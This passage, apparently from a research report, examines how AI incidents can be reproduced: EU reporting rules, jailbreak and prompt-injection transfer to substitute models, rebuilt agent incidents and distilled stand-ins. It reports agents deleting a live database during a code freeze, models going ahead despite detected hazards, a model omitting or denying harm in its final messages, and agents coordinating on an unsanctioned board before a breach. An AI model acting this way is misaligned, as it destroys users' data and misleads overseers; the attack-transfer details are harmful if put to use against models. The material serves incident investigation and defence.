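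They suggest different levels of detail for public reports, reproduction and court cases, but don't specify what belongs at each level. The hospital could tell the public what kind of attack it suffered and how large the effect was. An investigator reproducing the attack would also need the pattern, the settings and access to the model, under a confidentiality agreement. A court might need one patient's photograph and the model's answer to it, with evidence that nobody had altered either.

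Publishing only totals can still expose an individual report. If a regulator publishes figures for a type of incident once it has five reports, a competitor who files four false ones can subtract them from the total and work out the details of the fifth. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore favour broad categories over free text, possibly with random noise added through differential privacy. But if the categories are too broad, a developer can't learn from them whether its own system is at risk.

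Owners who fear exposing their secrets may not report incidents at all. Pustozerova and colleagues say aviation has handled this problem better. An EU regulation on aviation incidents requires authorities to remove identifying details and protects people who report incidents from punishment. Removing those details works well for a pilot's mistake, but it would be harder to hide who owns an AI model that only one company sells.

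### What EU law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the duty depends on harm, so a provider doesn't have to report a compromised agent that harmed nobody. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

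Article 73 also supports the first step of a replay. The provider must investigate a serious incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to repair the system immediately should therefore notify the authorities first and keep the old version.

The Act also requires logs, which must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues consider this too short for some attacks, because an attacker can compromise a system slowly and the logs of the first steps may be deleted before anyone notices. The rules don't specify which details of tool calls, memory changes or delegation the logs must contain.

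The code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models separately, and its signatories report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

These reports don't become public automatically. Article 78 requires authorities, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The same confidentiality covers information that providers of the most capable general-purpose models give the AI Office. Exceptions apply, including for criminal and administrative proceedings, so a report could still reach a court.

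None of this gives a victim or a competitor the right to replay an incident. But under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It could in principle use these powers to order something close to a controlled replay.

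### Who sets the terms

Without such an order, the owner decides who gets access, what they may see and what they may publish. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after severe incidents.

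METR gives some support to both sides. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR also acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But it stands by its conclusions and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where noted in the report. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

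The reply shows that OpenAI cooperated well, but the commenter's complaint is about owners who don't. An owner with more to hide could have ended access after the first visit, leaving the researchers with only the 285 selected transcripts. Voluntary access is still much better than none, since without it outsiders would have had only OpenAI's account.

Evidence that the model's owner doesn't control can partly make up for a lack of trust in the owner. METR could check the messages against the transcripts, but both came from OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own records and reported cutting off the intruders on July 13, which matches what METR saw in the transcripts. OpenAI first connected its agents to the attack partly because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found.

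## Trying the attack on a substitute model

A substitute model gives the investigator another source of evidence that the owner doesn't control. It's an existing model, unlike the replica in MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication*, which an attacker trains on the original's answers. The owner therefore reveals little or nothing, but the investigator learns directly only about the substitute. The result holds for the original only if the attack transfers, and researchers understand transfer better for simple classifiers than for LLMs.

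### Why attacks transfer

Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar weaknesses. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) makes this precise for classifiers. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. For a photograph, the gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker who can change the photograph only by a small total amount $\varepsilon$ raises the loss most by changing the pixels in the direction of the gradient.

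Suppose the attacker makes this change for model A, whose gradient is $g_A$, and then shows the altered photograph to model B, whose gradient is $g_B$. For changes small enough that the loss rises roughly in a straight line, B's loss goes up by

$$\Delta \ell_B \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert g_B \rVert \, R, \qquad R = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert \, \lVert g_B \rVert}.$$

The length of B's gradient, $\lVert g_B \rVert$, is B's sensitivity to input changes. $R$, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In a two-pixel photograph, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an alignment of 24/25, or 0.96, so the attack would do 96% as much damage to B as an attack of the same size made for B. If B's gradient were (4, −3) instead, the alignment would be 0 and the attack would do nothing to B.

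Transfer also depends on how much A's loss varies when A's developer retrains it on a different sample of the same kind of data:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_A^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_A\right]^2,$$

where the averages run over possible training sets $\mathcal{D}$. If $V$ is large, an attack on A probably exploits a quirk of one training run, which B is unlikely to share.

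Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the substitutes on up to 5,900 others. Attacks transferred better between better-aligned pairs. They also transferred better, on average, when made on simpler substitutes, even those trained on only a fifth of the data. Results for Android malware detectors were mostly the same. One exception was the random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. It was easy to fool when the attack changed nearly every pixel of a digit, but much harder when the attack changed only a few features of a malicious app.

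In these experiments, A is the substitute and B is the target, because an attacker prepares an attack on an available model and then uses it on another. An investigator with a recorded attack works in the opposite direction, so A is the original and B is the substitute. The alignment is the same in both directions, but now the substitute's sensitivity and the original's variability matter. A very sensitive substitute is more likely to reproduce the attack, but also more likely to fail on harmless noise. If the attack relied on a quirk of the original, it may fail on every substitute. The finding that simple substitutes work best is therefore useful mainly to attackers.

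Only someone with the original's gradients can calculate $R$, so the owner would have to do it, but the calculation is quick and doesn't involve running an attack. The owner could calculate $R$ for several public models and tell the investigator which one is best aligned with the original. This would reveal little about the original beyond which public model it resembles.

### Evidence from language models

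The formula doesn't apply directly to text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. LLM researchers instead compare how models represent text internally. Much of their work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. Another LLM scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its ten answers, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher.

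To compare two models, they took 10,000 ordinary prompts and found, for each one, the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbouring prompts for the two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|},$$

which is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. It was rarely above 0.5.

Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, for all 380 pairs of models, counting each direction separately. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Training one model on another's harmless answers increased both similarity and transfer, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer. A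 later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), attributes transfer to the way models represent text rather than to fragile safety training.

Investigators have good reason to trust a substitute that is highly similar to the original model, but not to reject one because its similarity is low. However, the study counts a jailbreak as successful if as few as one answer in ten is bad, so a jailbreak that transfers by this measure may still work far more often on one model than on the other.

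Whether an attack carries over from one model to another also depends on what the attack changes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change the numbers inside it. The paper compares two networks that give the same output for every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. Any altered input that fools one also fools the other. But if the second network's internal arrangement is a random rotation of the first's, an attack on the internal numbers is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 4,096 internal dimensions, the effect on the second network would be only about 1% as large on average.

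Gupta and colleagues tested attacks on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on the images worked almost as well on classifiers they weren't made for, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed on the other classifiers. They also made text jailbreaks using two of 16 models that accept both text and images, and tried them on the other 14. A single jailbreak could work on anywhere from none to all of the harmful requests, depending on the model. There was some evidence that jailbreaks worked better on models built on the same language model as those used to make them.

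Earlier studies found that malicious images don't transfer between models of this type, even though they transfer between image classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, explains that text enters these models through a shared tokenizer, but each model has its own component for converting images into internal numbers. An image attack therefore behaves much like an attack on the model's internals. Failing to reproduce a malicious-image attack on a different chatbot means very little.

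Even attacks of the same form vary a lot in how well they transfer between models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined strings that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Whether a string transferred depended on the model, the request and the string itself, since some strings worked on many requests and others on few. An investigator often has just one string from one incident and can't tell in advance whether it works on many requests.

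*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which drew on a competition to attack AI agents, found that attacks that beat robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and that weaker models were vulnerable to attacks made for many other models. An attack that beat a robust original should therefore also beat a weak substitute. If it doesn't, the investigator has some reason to doubt the report.

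*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 13 models from nine developers. The 464 participants planted instructions in material that an agent would read, and tried to make the agent take a harmful action without mentioning the action in its reply. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on several model families.

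Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that didn't work on any of the closed models. They deliberately selected attacks that didn't transfer, so we can't use the number to estimate how common such attacks are. They also warn that participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, which may make transfer look more common than it is. An investigator who adapts the attack this way is no longer testing the one that was reported.

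### Choosing a substitute

The best substitute is usually a model built on the same base model as the original. Many companies build their LLM by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on their own data. *One Leak Away* (2025) predicted which jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions of a Llama 2 chat model, using only the chat model's representations of the prompts before fine-tuning. The predictions were right about 75% of the time for a version that wasn't used to train the predictor, so much of the weakness seems to come from the base model.

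An investigator can make this choice only if the owner names the base model, and shares it if it isn't public. Under the reporting scheme of Bieringer and colleagues, the owner reports whether the weights come from an existing model, which one, and how they were adapted. Attackers who learn this can use the same base model to prepare attacks, as *One Leak Away* does using the base model's predictions, so an owner may prefer to tell only a vetted investigator. Fine-tuning can add or remove a weakness, so it's worth testing several fine-tuned versions as well as the base model.

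If the base model is secret, the investigator can try another model from the same family, such as an earlier version or a smaller one. In the 2025 agent competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar weaknesses, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The owner has to reveal only the family, though preferably also the version. For a well-known chatbot this is already public, but a company that has built its product on someone else's model without disclosing it would have to name its supplier.

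For a small classifier, the investigator can look for a model trained on similar data, or train one. The hospital from the earlier example would have to describe its photographs, including the type of camera, the patients and how doctors labelled the lesions, but wouldn't have to release any. Another hospital could then use a classifier trained on its own photographs. The results for handwritten digits suggest that a fairly small amount of similar data can be enough, though skin lesions vary much more than digits. Training a substitute LLM usually costs too much. Describing the training data can also reveal sensitive information, such as where a company bought its data or which patients a hospital treats.

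If none of these is possible, the investigator can use an unrelated model. The owner doesn't have to reveal anything about the original, and a victim who saved the malicious input can run the test without the owner's cooperation. An unrelated model is the least likely substitute to reproduce the attack. But if the attack works on several unrelated models, the weakness is probably widespread, which is the most useful thing for other developers to know.

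Any substitute model should ideally run on the investigator's own machine, because testing the attack on a model that another company hosts gives that company the malicious input and any private text in it.

### What a success or failure proves

Suppose a user reports that a certain prompt makes a company's chatbot reveal other customers' orders, and the company denies it. An investigator thinks the report is 50% likely to be true (all percentages here are invented). The investigator gives a substitute model some made-up orders to keep private and tries the prompt on it. The attack has a 30% chance of working on the substitute if the reported flaw is real, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The second figure is above zero because the substitute may be vulnerable to the prompt even if the company's chatbot isn't.

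If the attack works, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the flaw is real:

$$\Pr[\text{real} \mid \text{success}] = \frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 86\%.$$

If it fails, the probability is

$$\Pr[\text{real} \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 42\%.$$

Success on the substitute model is strong evidence of the flaw, because the attack is six times as likely to work there if the flaw is real as if it isn't. The attack would probably fail on the substitute either way, so a failure is only weak evidence against the flaw. A company that dismisses a report because the attack failed on a substitute is making a serious mistake.

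The figures depend heavily on the substitute, as the other two invented cases in this table illustrate.

| Substitute | Chance of success if the flaw is real | Chance of success if it isn't | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| A close relative of the original | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| A model that is easy to fool | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

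Using a close relative of the original model mostly makes a failed attack more informative. This is the owner's main benefit from naming the base model, since an owner who has received a false report wants a failed attack to count as evidence against it. An easily fooled substitute is nearly useless either way. The investigator can identify one by trying other attacks that the original is known to resist, and a matched control will reveal a model that misbehaves even without an attack.

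If the attack fails on a substitute, trying it on other substitutes gives stronger evidence than rerunning it on the same one, because even a thousand runs won't reveal a weakness that the substitute doesn't share. If five substitutes like the one in the example all resisted the attack, and their results were independent, the probability that the flaw is real would fall to about 18%. It would take ten failures to get it below 5%. In practice the results aren't independent, because developers use much of the same data and many of the same methods, so five failures would lower the probability by less.

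Researchers could use an archive of incidents to replace the invented percentages with measured ones. They could take old reports that owners had confirmed and others that owners had refuted, run the attacks on the same substitute model, and count the successes in each group. The results would be better than guesses, but they would apply only to similar attacks and similar original models.

Even a very convincing success against a substitute model only makes it likely that the original has the flaw. Testing on a substitute can't show how often the attack succeeds on the original or whether a repair works.

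### Which incidents suit this method

Substitutes work best when the attack exploits a weakness that many models share in how they handle input. Such attacks include jailbreaks, prompt injection, and altered images or files that fool a classifier. If the target was an agent, the investigator also has to rebuild its tools and files around the substitute.

A substitute model is poorly suited to testing a report of a backdoor in a single model, because the trigger would have no effect on a substitute that never learned from the poisoned data, even if the report were true. The exception is a backdoor planted in a public base model or dataset, because other models that use it may have the same backdoor. The investigator then needs a substitute that uses the same base model or data, and similarity in other respects doesn't matter much.

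Demontis and colleagues found that poisoned examples made to reduce one classifier's overall accuracy could also make others less accurate. The best substitutes were about as complex as the target, rather than simpler. The experiments didn't cover backdoors. But the investigator has to train the substitute on the poisoned examples, so the owner has to find them and hand them over.

A substitute is even less suited to reproducing the leak of a private record, because it can't reveal a record it wasn't trained on. If it does produce the right text, either the match is a coincidence or the record was also in its training data, perhaps because someone had posted it online. The investigator can still show that the same prompt makes the substitute recite some of its own training data, which confirms that the attack method works but not that the original model disclosed the record.

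Many incidents fall between these extremes, and there's no accepted way to tell in advance whether one will affect other models. Bieringer and colleagues call this an open research question. A quarter of the experts they consulted wanted incident reports to include an assessment of whether other systems could be affected, and Huntr already asks for this in its database. But when three of the researchers tried the scheme on five incidents, they disagreed on this question, among others. The scheme's own sample entry describes an attack that works on version 1.3 of a model but not on version 1.2 or 1.4. An investigator who substituted either of those versions would have seen the attack fail, even though the report was true.

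## Rebuilding the setting of an agent incident

When reproducing an agent incident, the choice of substitute model often matters less than the setting in which the agent worked. An agent with the password to a live database can destroy the database while following an ordinary instruction, and other models given the same task and password might well do the same. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) treats agent failures as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. Of the 487 events it catalogues, 92 were safety failures that no attacker triggered. If the investigator can rebuild the task, tools and permissions, a different model may reproduce the incident.

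### Turning a report into a claim

Wang and colleagues tested this idea with ROGUE-AI, a pipeline of LLM agents that collect public incident reports, rebuild the incidents and run current models on them. Press reports can get the cause wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The pipeline compares each report with the most detailed source it can open, such as a company's postmortem. Of 253 incident records, 76 needed a correction and 2 contradicted their sources. The pipeline also excludes incidents that can't be reproduced without training a model, which rules out most data poisoning. After these and other exclusions, 199 incidents remained.

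In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent. The deletion reportedly happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site.

Wang and colleagues break such a report into five parts. In their version of the Replit incident, the task is to fix a bug in a demo application, and the environment is a code repository under a freeze. The hazard is automated tests that use the live database, the action is running those tests, and the harm is the loss of live records. The claim to be tested is that agents lose the records more often when the hazard is present.

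### Two versions of the same world

A builder agent then writes two offline versions of the setting. In both, the agent under test works in an isolated container with a real command line, and its system prompt includes notice of the code freeze. The user asks it to fix a broken search for executives. According to a file in the repository, previews, tests and the live site share one database. In the incident version, running the tests rebuilds the table of executives in that database, which wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database instead.

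All the data in both versions is synthetic. The credentials are fake, and nothing connects to a real service. When the public sources leave out a detail, such as the system prompt, the builder uses a neutral default and labels it as a default.

Several checks enforce the five conditions for a fair comparison. A script that acts recklessly has to destroy the records in the incident version but not in the control. Code then compares the files, tools and prompts of the two versions to confirm that only the hazard differs. A model from a different developer than the builder model checks that an ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard. In this case it does, because programmers normally run the tests after fixing a bug. Every part of the build also has to match a sentence in a source, and a build fails if it adds a rule, pressure or a hint. When Wang and colleagues planted 80 such additions,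 this check caught 66.

After each session, code checks the final state for harm, in this case missing records. The check does not use the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message left out the harm or denied it.

### What the replications found

The pipeline produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, at about $3.28 each. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran three times in each version. Depending on the model, they caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. The hazards therefore caused nearly all of this harm. In seven replications, however, every control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, so something else may have caused part of the difference in harm.

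These averages combine very different cases. In 18 of the 108 replications, every model caused harm at least once, in 51 no model did, and in 39 only some did. A replication counted as reproducing the harm if any model had a single harmful session, and 57 (53%) met this lenient standard. Only 32 passed the statistical test for a supported cause.

Wang and colleagues report a much higher overall figure, 89%, because they went back to the 51 failures. LLM agents read the transcripts and judged whether the model or the rebuild had prevented the harm. Older or weaker models then reproduced 23 incidents in the unchanged setting. Another 16 were reproduced after changes to the rebuild, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a detail about the product. The controls got the same changes to keep the comparison fair. But trying more models and settings until one produces the harm makes a successful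 reproduction more likely. The 89% is good evidence that the reported harms can happen, but the 53% is a better measure of how many the five main models repeat.

### How much the model matters

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, compared with only 2% for differences between the five models. On average, the setting predicts whether an agent will cause harm far better than which of the five models it runs on. This is the best evidence that an investigator can often do without the original model.

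The 2% would probably have been higher with a wider range of models, since 23 incidents needed an older or weaker model. The models also differed much more when the agent read instructions from an untrusted source, with harm rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The choice of substitute therefore still matters a lot for prompt injection.

A small average difference can also hide a large one in a single incident. The five models together wiped the Replit records in about half of the incident sessions, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never did in 66 sessions. An investigator who had tried only that model would have concluded that the incident was very unlikely.

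Some of the 75% may also come from the builders' choices rather than from the incidents. To test this, another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the two versions had the same outcome, with the incident either repeating in both or in neither, in only 6 of the 11 cases. Chance explains part of the difference because there were only about three sessions per case. Still, anyone who rebuilds an incident from a short report has to invent much of the setting, and those inventions seem to affect the result.

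Models might also behave differently if they recognise a famous incident from their training data. Three models that saw the opening of each replication named the right incident in only 12 of the 108 cases, and those 12 reproduced about as often as the rest.

### Finding the cause and testing a repair

Because the setting is easy to change, a rebuild can also show which part of it matters. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the replications in which it caused harm most often, at rates of 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after every tool output. In the Replit case, they added a warning that the tests drop the live database. With notes about both the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, and no other model did so in more than 62%. With neutral notes of the same length, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions.

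Many agents failed to detect the hazard. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected it and went ahead anyway in 22 of 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49, so a warning alone wouldn't prevent these failures.

The owner can test other repairs in the same way. In one rebuilt incident, someone changed a tool's description after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the system recorded the approval under the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it recorded a cryptographic hash of the description and checked it at each call. Pustozerova and colleagues cite researchers who would treat the model in any agent as untrusted and enforce security in the system around it. A rebuild works well for testing such repairs, because they should work whatever the model outputs.

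### Results in shipped products

Wang and colleagues ran most of the replications in a simple agent program they had written. To see whether real products behave differently, they also ran ten of the destructive cases in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Nine of the ten caused no harm in either product, and in the Replit case both asked for permission. In the tenth, an agent copies a user's files and deletes the originals without detecting that the originals are only placeholders for documents stored in iCloud. Both products repeated this mistake in every session.

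Each product ran each case only three times. With no harm in three runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of harm still reaches 56%, so either product could fail quite often in any one of the nine cases. The result also doesn't show that the simple program exaggerates the danger, because the same two models caused harm in only one of 54 sessions when that program ran the same cases.

### A partial rebuild of the Hugging Face incident

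A rebuild can leave out much of a complicated event. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Redwood Research, the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the start of the coordination. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, in separate containers. Half the agents couldn't finish their task because the decryption key they needed had gone to another agent. A configuration file listed a message board, and no rule forbade messaging. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it, the first about a minute after the run began. In the control, the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, and none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

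So telling the agents about a shared channel was enough to get some of them to coordinate. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though a rule forbade them to message other workers. The instructions for that run also contained a sentence about scoring that wasn't in the incident reports, so we can't conclude that the rule made posting more common.

None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board. This fits the suspicion that impossible tasks drove the agents' behaviour. But agents with a key could finish their work and stop, so the rebuild can't show whether the impossible task or the extra time mattered more.

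The rebuild didn't include the escape from the test environment, because that depended on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also didn't use any of the models involved.

### What other tools rerun

Several other tools rerun incidents, but each reruns something different. Wang and colleagues describe two of them. Gensee used a live agent to reproduce part of the escape in the Hugging Face incident. Squidbrake takes the commands from 12 reported incidents and runs them against its own rules. That test can show whether a rule would have caught the commands, but not whether a model would issue them again.

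*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision in the original run. The software can then play back some steps from the recording and run others live with new code. In one test case, a user asks for a trade worth about $1,000, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. Playing back the mistaken order while running a repaired trading tool live shows whether the tool now blocks it.

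Playback preserves the model's exact decision without the model, which a rebuild can't do. But it tests the repair against only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their repaired tools, and no test based on the recordings could have detected 110 of them. They also wrote the six test incidents themselves, with simulated model outputs, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it works on real incidents.

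*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-Genie, a tool that rebuilds vulnerable software from an entry in the CVE catalogue, writes an exploit and checks that the exploit works. It reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. It suits incidents that began with a flawed library or server rather than with a model's decision.

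CVE-Genie also shows why automated rebuilding needs independent checks. When the real software wouldn't install, its builder agents sometimes made a simplified imitation. In a test on 15 flaws, removing the agents that review the work increased false reproductions by 47%.

| Tool | What it reruns | Source of the agent's decision | Main material needed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI | The decision in a rebuilt setting, with a control | Any available model | Public reports | 96 incidents |
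| Gensee | Part of one escape | A live agent | Public reports | 1 incident |
| Squidbrake | Reported commands | The original incident | The commands | 12 incidents |
| Chronicle | Chosen steps of a recorded run | The recording, or a live model call | The owner's recording | 6 test incidents |
| CVE-Genie | A software exploit | None | The software's source code | 428 flaws |

### What the owner has to reveal

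A rebuild doesn't need the model's weights or training data, and synthetic records can replace those of real users. But the rebuild does need the context the agent acted in, which public reports often leave out. Of the 51 replications that failed in the main runs, 11 needed a product detail that was missing from the report. In four prompt-injection cases, the missing detail was that the product displays images in the agent's replies. The attacker gets the agent to include an image address that contains private data, and the product sends that data to the attacker when it loads the image. Once the rebuilds included the missing details, 8 of the 11 replications succeeded.

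Attempts to reproduce twelve incidents failed. Seven involved destructive actions or cloud systems, and their reports include the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it. In the other five, no model took the reported step. Two of these five were prompt-injection attacks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected requests as attacks and refused them.

Missing details matter less when the investigator can look them up. Ullah and colleagues took 15 software flaws that the tool CVE-Genie reliably reproduced, then withheld some of the information about them. CVE-Genie still reproduced 11 without the security advisory, 10 without the code change that fixed the flaw, and 9 from a short description alone. It could search the source code for what was missing, but an investigator can't recover a private conversation that way.

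| Detail | Why a rebuild may need it | Risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and standing rules | They affect which actions seem reasonable | Usually low |
| Tools, versions and permissions | They determine what the agent can damage | May help an attacker |
| How the product displays replies | Displaying a reply can leak data | Low, since users can often see it |
| System prompt | It can encourage or discourage the action | May be a trade secret |
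| Earlier conversation | It may have led the agent to the harmful step | May contain personal data |
| Tool output before the action | It may have shown or hidden the hazard | May contain passwords or company data |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports give each tool's version and access requirements, while developers keep fuller internal records of what the tools returned. Even good logs can leave out part of the setting. For example, a browser agent's log may not show that the user agreed to a website's data collection in an earlier session.

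The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish traces of what engineers asked and what agents did. Full traces would fill many of the gaps, but they could also expose the system prompt and users' data. Chawla and Koul remove secrets before storing a recording and keep the structure their tests need. For a rebuild, it's safer to replace a secret with a fake of the same kind than to leave a blank, because an agent that notices missing information may act differently.

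The owner could also reduce the context before sharing it. It could rebuild the incident privately with the full context, then remove or replace one piece at a time and rerun it to see which pieces matter. It would then publish only those pieces, with synthetic data. In the Replit case, the most important fact is that development work used the same database as the live site, and publishing that would not expose the model's weights or training data.

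An outsider can also build the setting and send it to the owner. Running all the replications on one model costs between $0.54 and $47, and the owner only has to connect the model to the test program. The owner could then privately run the incident and its control on the original model and publish the two harm counts. Outsiders would still have to trust that the owner had used the right model, but they would know exactly what setting it was tested in.

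## Distilling a stand-in model with the owner's help

A rebuilt setting still needs a model to run in it, and sometimes every available substitute behaves well where the original failed. The owner can then make a stand-in by knowledge distillation, which trains a second model, the student, on the original's answers to a set of inputs called the transfer data. Investigators receive only the student, so the original's weights never leave the owner's machines. However, a student can match the original well on ordinary inputs without failing as it did in the incident, or can fail in the same way for a different reason.

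### The training loss

A classifier computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, first divide each score $z_i$ by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

This is the same temperature that controls how often an LLM picks an unlikely token. Suppose the hospital's classifier sorted lesions into moles, melanomas and warts, and gave one photograph scores of 4, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At a temperature of 4, they are 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. "Mole" is the top label both times, but the softened values make it much clearer that the photograph looks more like a melanoma than a wart. This is valuable in an incident because the runner-up label suggests which mistake an attacker could most easily cause.

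The student's training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L = \alpha \, L_{\text{label}} + (1 - \alpha) \, T^2 \sum_i p_i(T) \log \frac{p_i(T)}{q_i(T)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The label term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal by a factor of about $T^2$, so the formula multiplies by $T^2$ to compensate.

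A student might give the same photograph scores of 4, 0 and 1, which puts the two wrong labels in the wrong order. Its top label is still "mole", and its label term equals the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, the divergence is only 0.03. At a temperature of 4, it is 0.23 after multiplying by 16, so training pushes nearly eight times as hard to correct the order.

Hinton and colleagues found that a small label term improves the student's accuracy. But an incident consists of wrong answers, and the label term pulls the student towards right ones, so an owner making a stand-in should probably set $\alpha$ to zero.

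"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made only 74. The large network had trained on digits shifted by a pixel or two, but the data used for distillation contained no shifted digits. A student model can therefore acquire some of what the original learned from particular examples without seeing those examples.

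Because these small probabilities reveal so much, some developers train a model to give misleading ones so that nobody can distil it. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, partly overcame one such defence. An owner that uses such a defence should distil its stand-in from an undefended version of the model, provided that version fails in the same way.

### How closely students match

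Students often match their teachers poorly, even when they have the same design and could in principle match them perfectly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) set $\alpha$ to zero and measured the students' fidelity. When the teacher was a tiny digit classifier trained on only 200 images, a student given enough transfer data agreed with it on over 99% of test images. When the teacher was a larger network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the transfer data. For a teacher that averaged five such networks, the highest agreement was 86%.

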